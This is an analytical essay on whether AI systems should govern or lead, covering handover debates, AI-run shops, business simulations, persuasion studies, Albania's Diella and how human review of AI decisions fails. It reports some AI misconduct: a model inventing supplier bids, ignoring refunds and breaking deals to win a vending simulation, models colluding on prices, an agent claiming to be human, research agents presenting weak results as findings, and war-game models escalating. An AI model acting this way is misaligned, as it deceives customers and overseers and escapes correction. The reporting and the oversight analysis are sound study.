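Knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to command, and the philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A consultant may understand haulage better than Ruth Amsel does, but that doesn't make him the chief executive of Tarn Freight. Expertise gives even less of a claim to authority in government, because citizens can't leave a country as easily as drivers can leave a company. Citizens also disagree about what counts as wise rule, so somebody would have to choose which AI system was wise enough, and that person would hold a great deal of power.

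Both supporters and opponents of AI government can use a test proposed by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In his view, an authority is justified if people would do better by following its directives than by acting on their own judgement, unless deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. Software that sets drug doses could easily pass this test, but software that chooses people's spouses would fail even if it chose better than they would. The two sides disagree about how much of politics is like choosing a spouse in this respect.

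Accuracy isn't always the main aim, even in high-stakes decisions such as jury verdicts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in his newsletter thezvi, accepts that AI jurors would apply the law more accurately, but says that juries exist to check the state and protect the innocent. He would prefer human jurors who can consult an AI system and would have to overrule it deliberately if they disagreed. This answers part of Brennan's argument, but it does little for defendants convicted by inattentive human juries.

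Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares government by AI to autocracy, whose advocates have claimed since antiquity that it makes faster and better decisions. He doubts that it does, but says people should refuse to trade legitimacy for efficiency even if it did. John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that even a despot of superhuman ability who managed everything well would make his subjects passive. With no say in public affairs, they would stop thinking about them and lose the ability to run them.

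Mill did not extend this reasoning to India, which he had helped to govern as an official of the East India Company. He thought despotism acceptable for peoples he considered insufficiently advanced, as long as it improved them. People who claim superior competence also tend to decide who lacks it. The comparison with autocracy is less useful for predicting how AI would behave, because an aligned system might have none of a despot's greed or fear of rivals. But Mill's worry about passivity would be just as serious under a kind ruler.

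The practical objection is that people might have no way to correct a mistake. Suppose that an AI government with good values would improve on human government by 10 units a year, that one with bad values would do worse by 50, and that there is a 10% chance of getting the bad one. Over 40 years, an irrevocable handover has an expected value of 160 units:

0.9 × 10 × 40 − 0.1 × 50 × 40 = 160

If people could notice bad rule and end it after five years, the expected value would rise to 335 units. They could give up almost half of the gains from good AI government to keep the power to revoke it, and still be about as well off as under an irrevocable handover. But if the chance of bad values were 1%, an irrevocable handover would be worth 376 units, and a revocable one with half the gains only about 196. Unless people value self-government for its own sake, the case for keeping the power to correct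 AI depends heavily on how far they can trust its alignment before they give it authority.

Many people probably value self-government for its own sake. Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian translation of his New York Times column, asks whether Americans would press a button that made China overwhelmingly dominant, with no way for Americans to take control back, but made them richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and no need to work. Some readers would refuse because they distrust China, which makes the case less comparable to an AI built to serve them. Others would refuse even if they were sure of being treated well, because they want their country to govern itself.

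### The quarrel of autumn 2026

Dean Ball claims that people in the AI industry share a "silent consensus" that human primacy will end. The claim is difficult to check because, as he says in OpenAI's essay, they usually whisper this view or leave it unsaid. The consensus also covers people who want very different things, since Ball includes futures in which machines care for everyone, a few people rule, or everybody loses power. He told the news site Axios that the view was extremely common "in AI safety circles", but that only some of those who hold it think the outcome would be good. Much of the consensus may therefore consist of people who expect human primacy to end and are trying to prevent it.

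Some public remarks fit Ball's description. In 2017 Sam Altman wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon observed that organisations tend to give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. Others in the industry reject the idea. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Jan Leike has disavowed it, and Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, wants humans to keep control. These remarks don't show how common either view is.

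Ball calls his own position "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient, he argues that humans should stay in control because they built civilisation, even if AI systems join the conversation. The newspaper's critic replies that Ball offers no account of virtue or of what human control is for. Sutton could also agree that humans built civilisation and draw the opposite conclusion, since AI is a product of that civilisation.

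The dispute became public with an Axios report about Anthropic, which CiOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* dates to 25 November 2026. According to Yeni Şafak, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that some employees associated with Amodei had come to agree that humans will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Nobody quoted in Yeni Şafak's account says so under their own name. The sources may be right, but outsiders can't tell how many employees they meant or how much authority those employees would give up.

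Axios also cited Amodei's own statements. HeadTopics' *Anthropic創設者がAI統治に関するAxios報道を反論 人間による制御の重要性を強調* lists a February 2026 interview in which he spoke favourably of entrusting AI with important decisions about life and safety, and his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which raises the possibility that AI systems might distribute economic resources. Further evidence comes from an old internal slide by Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, quoted in Obsolete. It contains a question about the company's vision for a better world, followed in brackets by "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase might be a goal, a joke or a prompt for discussion.

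Amodei replied the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called the accusation absurd and government by AI "a terrible idea", and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI run the world, which he opposes, with letting it complete whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He has mixed views on automating whole tasks, because it can save lives but also destroy jobs faster than people can adapt.

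Before the report appeared, Altman had said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither named Anthropic, but Axios presented their remarks as aimed at Amodei's outlook. Yeni Şafak, again drawing on the Axios report, adds that competitors privately worry about talk of ceding control because it provokes political opposition. They could have that worry and also sincerely oppose a handover.

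Amodei answered that some AI chief executives repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. He is right that the large developers all sell systems that complete longer tasks with less supervision, but this doesn't show that either he or his rivals are insincere. He cited Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its existing models in autonomous weapons as evidence of his own commitment, although he has also said that such weapons might one day be needed to defend democracy. The three executives' public statements agree on the central question.

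### No plan and no vote

Mowshowitz considers the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but thinks the argument over who favours handover misses a larger problem. He argues that no AI company has a stable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and he calls the industry's position "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks every alternative to handover he knows of, except not building superintelligence, would be worse or would soon collapse.

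The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects human control of AI to be unstable, partly because AI would work so much faster than people. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he imagines an employee who thinks and works a thousand times faster than his boss. Even if the employee wants to obey, he has to wait a very long time for each instruction. For an AI that fast, the two hours Amsel takes to approve a price would be like 83 days, and waiting until the next morning for an answer would be like waiting years. She could give it only very general orders, and it would have to decide everything else itself.

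Barak proposes using trusted AI systems to monitor the others and keeping the trusted ones ahead. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on the pace of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. There may still be a way that Barak hasn't found. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, reject the premise altogether because they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Mowshowitz's own alternative isn't obviously stable either, since it would fail if one determined developer went ahead.

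Obsolete argues that a democratic approach would begin by asking the public whether to build AI that can replace human labour, which nobody has done. Companies ask people only how they would adjust the product. For example, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, consulted about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic's model should behave, but Anthropic decided what to do with the answers.

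Amodei has suggested that representative governments could contribute to that constitution. In February he said he wouldn't involve them yet because legislatures are so slow, which is hard to reconcile with his refusal to trade legitimacy for efficiency. He was, however, talking about a company's document rather than the government of a country. In September he told CBS that he favoured some form of joint oversight by democratic governments. He expected that to take years, but he has written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

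Societies have rarely voted on an invention before it was built. Elected governments could have stopped AI development but have so far allowed it, which is a weak form of consent. Obsolete claims that voters would refuse if asked, but this is a guess, because most polls have asked about the pace and regulation of AI rather than whether to build it. The objection that the public never consented is strongest against the developers. The more transformative they say AI will be, the harder it is for them to treat building it as an ordinary business decision.

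### When tasks add up to governing

Amodei's distinction works well for a single task, since a self-driving car doesn't govern anyone. But suppose a city lets software drive its buses. The software then sets the timetable to prevent delays, and later the routes, because the timetable depends on them. Finally it sets the fares, because they affect how many people use each route. Each step is a reasonable technical improvement. By the end, software determines which neighbourhoods have cheap transport to work, although the council never voted to give up control of transport policy.

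Steering a bus carries out someone else's decision, but choosing its route is an exercise of authority, because it puts some residents' interests ahead of others' and binds people who never agreed to it. By that standard, deciding who receives a new cancer drug first is governing, though designing the drug is not. Distributing resources among citizens, a possibility Amodei raised in 2024, is also governing, even if it looks like a job for economists.

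Keeping the final vote may not be enough to leave the council in control if software proposes the routes, because whoever chooses the options can often choose the result. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, calls this "agenda control" and distinguishes it from removing people from a decision or giving AI a vote.

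Suppose that Tarn's board has three directors and three options for the northern depot. The first director ranks them close, sell, keep; the second ranks them sell, keep, close; and the third ranks them keep, close, sell. A majority therefore prefers closing to selling, selling to keeping, and keeping to closing. If the software first schedules a vote between closing and selling, closing wins, and then loses to keeping. If it starts with selling against keeping, selling wins, and then loses to closing. As long as the directors vote for what they prefer each time, the option that enters last wins. The software could therefore decide what happens to the depot by choosing the order of the votes, even though it has no vote itself.

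Government advisers have always had some power over which options leaders consider. In Social Europe's *The Five Stages of AI Grief*, an academic describes asking a chatbot for options that the White House's chief economist could present to the president during a shortage of home carers. It produced detailed proposals with costs and, without being asked, a political strategy for selling them. A president could still reject the proposals. But if the same model also wrote the rival proposals, briefed Congress and answered voters' questions, the president, Congress and voters might never see an option it had left out.

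Amodei accepts that one chain of tasks could escape control, and says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. For most other tasks, he wants governments, companies and consumers to decide separately what to automate. That protects against one person deciding for everybody, but each of them could approve automation that is sensible on its own without anyone deciding how much to automate overall.

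## Whether AI systems can do the work of leaders

The urgency of these disputes depends on how much of a leader's work AI can already do. That work consists of deciding, getting people to obey, and answering for the result. Researchers have tested AI on deciding far more than on the other two, mostly in very small businesses and simulations.

### Running a shop

In June 2025 Anthropic revealed that a version of its model Claude had been running a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers. Staff from Andon Labs, an AI safety company that ran the project with Anthropic, restocked the shelves. Anthropic explained that they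 also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the business did better and largely stopped having weeks with losses. Anthropic switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. It also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval Claudius needed for financial decisions.

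The manager probably deserves little of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but while it refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of an item instead of part of it. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its manager. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, which is a bad sign for any company that hopes to have one copy of an AI system supervise another. The shop benefited much more from a simple procedure that required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

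People still had to step in. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a price for onions months in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius offered another employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When it held a vote on what to call its manager, staff manipulated it into announcing that a colleague named Mihir was the new chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Few human managers would have known about the onion law, but most would have noticed that a vote on their boss's name was being used to replace the boss.

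Claudius also needed a person's approval for every purchase, so Anthropic had delegated the work of running the shop without giving up control of it. The job was unusually hard because many customers were trying to trick the agent. Wall Street Journal journalists did the same when they tested a version with $1,000 to spend. According to Futurism, that version bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended up in financial ruin.

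### A simulated year of trading

Real shops are slow to produce results and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the simulation, in which each model runs a vending-machine business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

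In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500, according to Futurism. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, almost eight times as much as Opus 4.6. That figure isn't a human player's actual score, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

Claude Opus 5, a later model, made more money, partly by cheating. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it averaged a record $11,182 in a version of the simulation where several models compete. It invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It also broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*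 (2026). The models had begun by coordinating their prices, so customers may have gained from some of the broken agreements. It is hard to tell how much better Opus 5 is than Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.6 earned its $8,000 in a different version of the test.

So far, better conduct has not come with higher scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a newer model as a step back towards the earlier misconduct. A company that chose its AI manager by final balance alone would tend to pick the less honest one, as Hendrycks's argument about selection predicts. But a handful of models is thin evidence for a general rule. A real business that cheated its customers might also lose money later through lawsuits or lost trade, and a score taken after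 one year would miss much of that loss.

### Decisions that pay off late

A chief executive may wait years to find out whether a new product was a mistake. In 2024 researchers at Cambridge tried to test this kind of decision, and Harvard Business Review published their results under the title "AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs". According to heise online's *AI as boss*, the researchers built a simplified mathematical model of the American car industry and had 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o play it.

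In a game where players acted as chief executives, GPT-4o did better than humans on profitability and market share but worse when something unpredictable happened, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Vlamis reports in *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment* that the game's virtual board dismissed the AI sooner than it dismissed the humans. The experiment is weak evidence of how current AI would compare with experienced chief executives, because GPT-4o is long out of date and the humans were students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank.

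Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 models on a longer problem, running a battery company for eight simulated years. Each year, the model set prices, forecast sales and divided a research budget between an established technology, which initially brought in about 80% of revenue, and a new one, which brought in the rest. The exercise is popular in business schools, so the researchers changed the names of the company and its products to stop the models from recalling published solutions. They compared the results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

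Scores rose with newer models and then fell. Models from 2022 and 2023 did worse than the students, but several from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, released later that year, scored below it. These later models tended to make good profits from the old battery and neglect the new one. GPT-5, for example, stopped research on the new technology because it would take too long to pay off. When the researchers told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly, while o3-mini spent so much on it that the simulated company fired it.

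The students had an advantage because they were taking a course on how established companies respond to new technologies. The exercise is also built around a new technology that is worth developing. Real companies often invest in technologies that fail, so a model that refuses to spend money on an unproven battery is sometimes right.

The ranking depends on what the company's owners want, too. Allen and McDonald gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final revenue from the new technology. Suppose that a cautious model scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 on these measures, and a balanced one scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, the balanced model wins by 0.63 to 0.47. But suppose the owners give profit a weight of *w* and split the rest equally between the other two measures. The overall scores are then:

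Cautious: 0.9*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*)

Balanced: 0.6*w* + 0.65(1 − *w*)

The cautious model wins if *w* is more than about 0.57. Shareholders who plan to sell next year might prefer a weight that high, but the engineers developing the new battery would strongly oppose it. Being better at strategy would help a model reach either goal but would not determine which goal the company should have.

Forecasting avoids this problem because an event either happens or doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, scores forecasters by the average squared difference between the probability they give and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored about 0.08 and the best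 language model about 0.10. It estimated that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued, with a range of about two years.

An AI system that forecast as well as the best humans would be a valuable adviser to Ruth Amsel at Tarn Freight. But she needs to know what will happen if she closes the northern depot and if she keeps it open. She can do only one, so nobody can check the other forecast. Even two perfect forecasts would not settle how many drivers' jobs to risk for a given profit.

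### Choosing what to work on

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people supervised the work Claude led. Leading a project under supervision is closer to the job of Tarn's depot manager than to Amsel's, because somebody else can still cancel the project. But the increase took only six months, and many people learn to run organisations by running projects.

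A more independent test found that AI agents struggled with the judgement that research requires. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

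The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like those of the original researchers, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and more than half their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, that model failed in nearly all the same ways.

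These are failures of leadership as much as of science, because a project's leader has to decide what would count as success, when to abandon a plan and how to use the remaining money. The evidence is limited to two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Two members of the team, Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued publicly that AI would transform society slowly, although they did not do the grading.

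Both results could be accurate, because much AI research consists of improving a number that a computer can check within hours. An agent can lead that kind of work without being able to tell whether a question is worth asking.

### Getting people to follow

A leader who can't persuade people will struggle to keep their support, and AI is already very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI, and rated it again.

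The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems beat them by 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

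The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

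In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. But most of the effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation. A manager talks to the same staff every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

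People also obey leaders who haven't persuaded them. Tarn's depot manager closes the depot although he thinks Amsel is wrong, and Amsel could get little done if she had to win every argument first. Two older studies tested obedience more directly. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013) asked people to rename computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes and urged them to continue when they wanted to stop. When a human gave the orders, 86% carried on to the end, compared with 46% when a small humanoid robot gave them.

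Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) similarly found, in four experiments with 1,701 people, that participants were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. In that case, the AI's weaker authority was an advantage. Both studies predate today's models, and neither put anyone's job at risk, so they may understate how readily employees would obey an AI that could dismiss them.

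Some people now work for an AI manager. Fortune (2026) describes a café and a shop where Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge. At the café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and offered one the job. At the shop, in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so they have the same reason to follow Luna's instructions as Tarn's drivers have to follow its routing software. The behaviour of two employees with guaranteed pay is not evidence of how a workforce of 4,000 would respond if an AI system cut its wages.

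### Answering for the result

Albania's AI "minister", Diella, is a good test of who takes responsibility when a government gives software a public office. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. He also said that it would make no final decisions, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it would choose the winner of a contract or help an official who did. According to the Greek site Reporter.gr, the government did not explain how people would oversee it. Formal responsibility is clearer, because the presidential decree that appointed the cabinet made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella.

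The first legal challenge came from Anila Bisha, the actress on whom the government modelled Diella's image and voice. Her contract covered only e-Albania, the public services website where Diella began as a chatbot, and ended on 31 December 2025, according to the Greek site Newsit. She could not sue Diella, so she sued the cabinet, Rama, the state's digital agency and a private company. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea (2026) reported in March that she wanted €1 million, and that a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but would hear the case. A government spokeswoman called the claim unreasonable.

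Criminal investigations have also focused on people. Digi24 reports that anti-corruption prosecutors accused the deputy prime minister of violating equal treatment in public tenders, and that the Constitutional Court disqualified her from office in February 2026, a decision Rama criticised. Prosecutors also put the director and deputy director of the digital agency, which built Diella, under house arrest. The allegations in that case range from rigging tenders to kidnapping a businessman to make him withdraw from one. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, Sula (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money.

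These are accusations, and the reported charges don't concern a decision that Diella made, so they can't show whether software would award contracts more fairly than officials do. But they point to a weakness in Rama's argument that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals, because the people who build and run it may still favor their friends or fear reprisals.

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports that in October 2025 Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director, a position that many countries' laws reserve for humans. If SKAI casts the deciding vote for a disastrous investment, the fund and its other directors will have to answer for it.

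### What the tests leave out

AI does best when results arrive quickly and people agree on the goal.

| Task | When results arrive | Agreement on the goal | How AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a stranger's opinion | Within minutes | High | Beat elite debaters |
| Running a vending machine | Within days | High | Made money, but far less than a strong human strategy might |
| Forecasting events | After weeks or months | High | Slightly behind the best humans in October 2025 |
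| Answering an open research question | After days of work | Experts have to judge | Both papers rejected |
| Running a simulated battery company | After several simulated years | Owners may disagree | Late-2025 models fell below the student average |

The pattern could change, because newer models have replaced those used in several of these tests. Simulations also shorten the delay, since a model can finish eight simulated years at the battery company in one session, without staff leaving for a rival or the government changing the law.

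No published experiment has put an AI system in charge of a large organisation for several years, with employees who could resign or strike. None has tested whether people would accept an AI's decision about whose jobs to cut, or whose town should get a hospital, when they disagreed about what was fair. Researchers know even less about armies and governments. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models control eight imaginary countries in a war game. All five models showed some tendency to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, and the study did not test whether soldiers would obey an AI's orders.

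In Dean Ball's imaginary company, AI outperforms even people who use it. A more basic gap in the evidence is that most experiments compare AI with people working without it, so they can't show whether a manager who uses AI still adds anything. Hackenburg and colleagues stopped the debaters from pasting in text so that they couldn't use AI replies, and Allen and McDonald's more recent students were told not to use ChatGPT.

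A company with hundreds of similar depots could test directly whether AI systems can do the work of leaders. It would randomly assign each depot either to an AI system that makes every management decision or to a human manager who uses the same system and can overrule it. The company would have to decide in advance how to score the results, counting accidents, complaints and staff turnover as well as profit.

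The number of depots it needed in each group would be roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the usual variation in growth between depots and *δ* is the difference the company wants to detect. The other numbers are standard values that give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose growth typically varies by 10 percentage points. To detect a gap of three points, like the one between firms growing at 7% and 10% a year, a one-year trial would need about 175 depots in each group. To detect a gap of one point, it would need almost 1,600. Running the trial for five years would cut these numbers to about 35 and 315, provided that one year's luck didn't carry over into the next.

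Tarn could run a cheaper test on Amsel's pricing decisions. Whenever she overruled the software, a lottery would determine which price the customer got. After a few hundred cases, the company would know whether her corrections made money. It could also measure how many customers left while she was deciding. A lottery would be reckless for decisions that Tarn couldn't reverse, such as closing a depot. The test would also count corrections as failures when she made them for reasons other than profit, such as sparing a driver a dangerous night journey.

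Even if AI clearly did better in the depots, that would not show that it could replace Amsel, because people at headquarters would still choose the company's strategy and deal with its board. To compare chief executives in the same way, researchers would need hundreds of companies willing to choose theirs at random. For a government, they would also need voters to agree beforehand on what counts as success, and elections are largely about that question.

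## Whether people who delegate to AI stay in control

Ruth Amsel could keep all her formal powers at Tarn Freight and still lose control of the company to the software that sets its prices, routes and shifts. Competition may push her to go from delegating decisions to handing over control, but this could also happen in a company with no rivals, because one person can check only a limited number of decisions.

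### One reviewer and 6,000 decisions

Suppose Tarn's software makes 6,000 decisions an hour, of which 30 are harmful, such as a shift that leaves a driver too tired to drive safely. Amsel appoints a reviewer who can check 60 decisions an hour. If she picks them at random, she checks 1% of all decisions and can expect to catch 1% of the harmful ones. In an eight-hour day, she would catch two or three, while more than 230 others take effect. Checking every decision would take 100 reviewers, who might cost more than the software saves.

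Sorting the decisions by risk can work far better. If a second program ranks them and 20 of the 30 harmful ones land in the top 60, the reviewer could catch as many as 20 an hour. But the sorting program determines which decisions she sees, and the ten it misses may have something in common. For example, if it learned to recognize dangerous shifts from drivers' complaints, it may miss the shifts of drivers who are afraid to complain. The reviewer's record would look excellent, but she wouldn't know about those shifts. A sorting program built on the same model as the scheduling software would be especially likely to share its blind spots, as Anthropic's shopkeeping agent and its AI manager did.

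To find out how many harmful decisions the sorting misses, she has to check fewer of the top-ranked decisions, so she catches fewer harmful ones. Suppose she uses ten of her 60 checks each hour on random decisions from outside the top 60. If ten of those 5,940 decisions are harmful, she finds one about every 59 hours, or about 34 in a year of 2,000 working hours. This prevents very little harm, but it lets Tarn estimate roughly how many harmful decisions are getting through.

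Reviewers can also look bad for disagreeing with software that is usually right. Suppose the reviewer objects to 90% of the harmful decisions she sees and only 5% of the harmless ones. In 6,000 random checks, she makes 27 correct objections and about 299 mistaken ones, so about 11 in 12 of her objections are mistaken. A manager who looked at that record would probably tell her to trust the software. Yet if a harmful decision costs Tarn £5,000 and a mistaken objection costs £50, her objections save £135,000 and cost about £15,000.

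Some decisions take effect before anyone can check them. A customer may accept a price within seconds, and armies have reason to act just as fast. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American army corps that used an AI system called Maven to find targets. With 20 people, the corps performed about as well as a unit that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war, so by a rough count each target now gets a hundredth of the human attention.

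### What people do with bad advice

To catch a bad decision, the reviewer also has to recognise that it is bad. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how well people recognise wrong answers, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the first of their three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and to confidently give the obvious wrong answer to the rest.

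In a study by Shaw and Nave, people working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People with access to a chatbot got 71.0% right when its advice was correct and 31.5% right when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed faulty advice 79.8% of the time. Their confidence was 11.7 percentage points higher than that of people working alone, although about half of the advice was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny.

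The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. It gave the wrong answer that people find most tempting, so many of those who followed it might have made the same mistake alone. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Following the chatbot could even be sensible. If it is right a proportion *q* of the time, and people go on treating it in the same way, they do better with it than without it when

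71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) > 45.8

which is true whenever *q* is more than about 0.36. Most current AI systems would easily beat that on ordinary questions. An executive who defers to such a system will usually look wise, but she offers little protection on the occasions when it fails.

In the second experiment, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 20.4% of puzzles right when its advice was faulty. A 30-second limit lowered this to 12.1%. In the third, the researchers paid some participants for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. People can therefore get better at catching errors, but even this group followed faulty advice more often than not.

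Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people, but the experiments used puzzles, not management decisions. A chief executive knows far more about her company than most people know about trick questions, but she rarely learns within seconds whether she was right.

Soldiers may be harder to mislead than the general public. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. The cadets then saw advice presented as coming from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the researchers counted only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for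 differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Military training may explain the difference, but so may timing, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. A good overseer should give more weight to better-tested advice, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving Tarn's software could therefore make its reviewer less likely to notice the mistakes that remain.

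People can also reject advice they should accept. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, dismissed this. In the experiment, participants in both groups kept their first answer after correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers count as aversion to algorithms. This may be an overestimate because, judging by the number of trials, the researchers seem to have included cases where the advice agreed with the person's first answer.

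### Dependence outside the laboratory

In everyday use, people seldom surrender their judgement to AI so completely that it shows in a single conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 for their potential to lead users to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the AI, or act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

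Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a romantic partner, and a few regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the worrying ones were rated positively more often than average, so users may be satisfied without having stayed in control.

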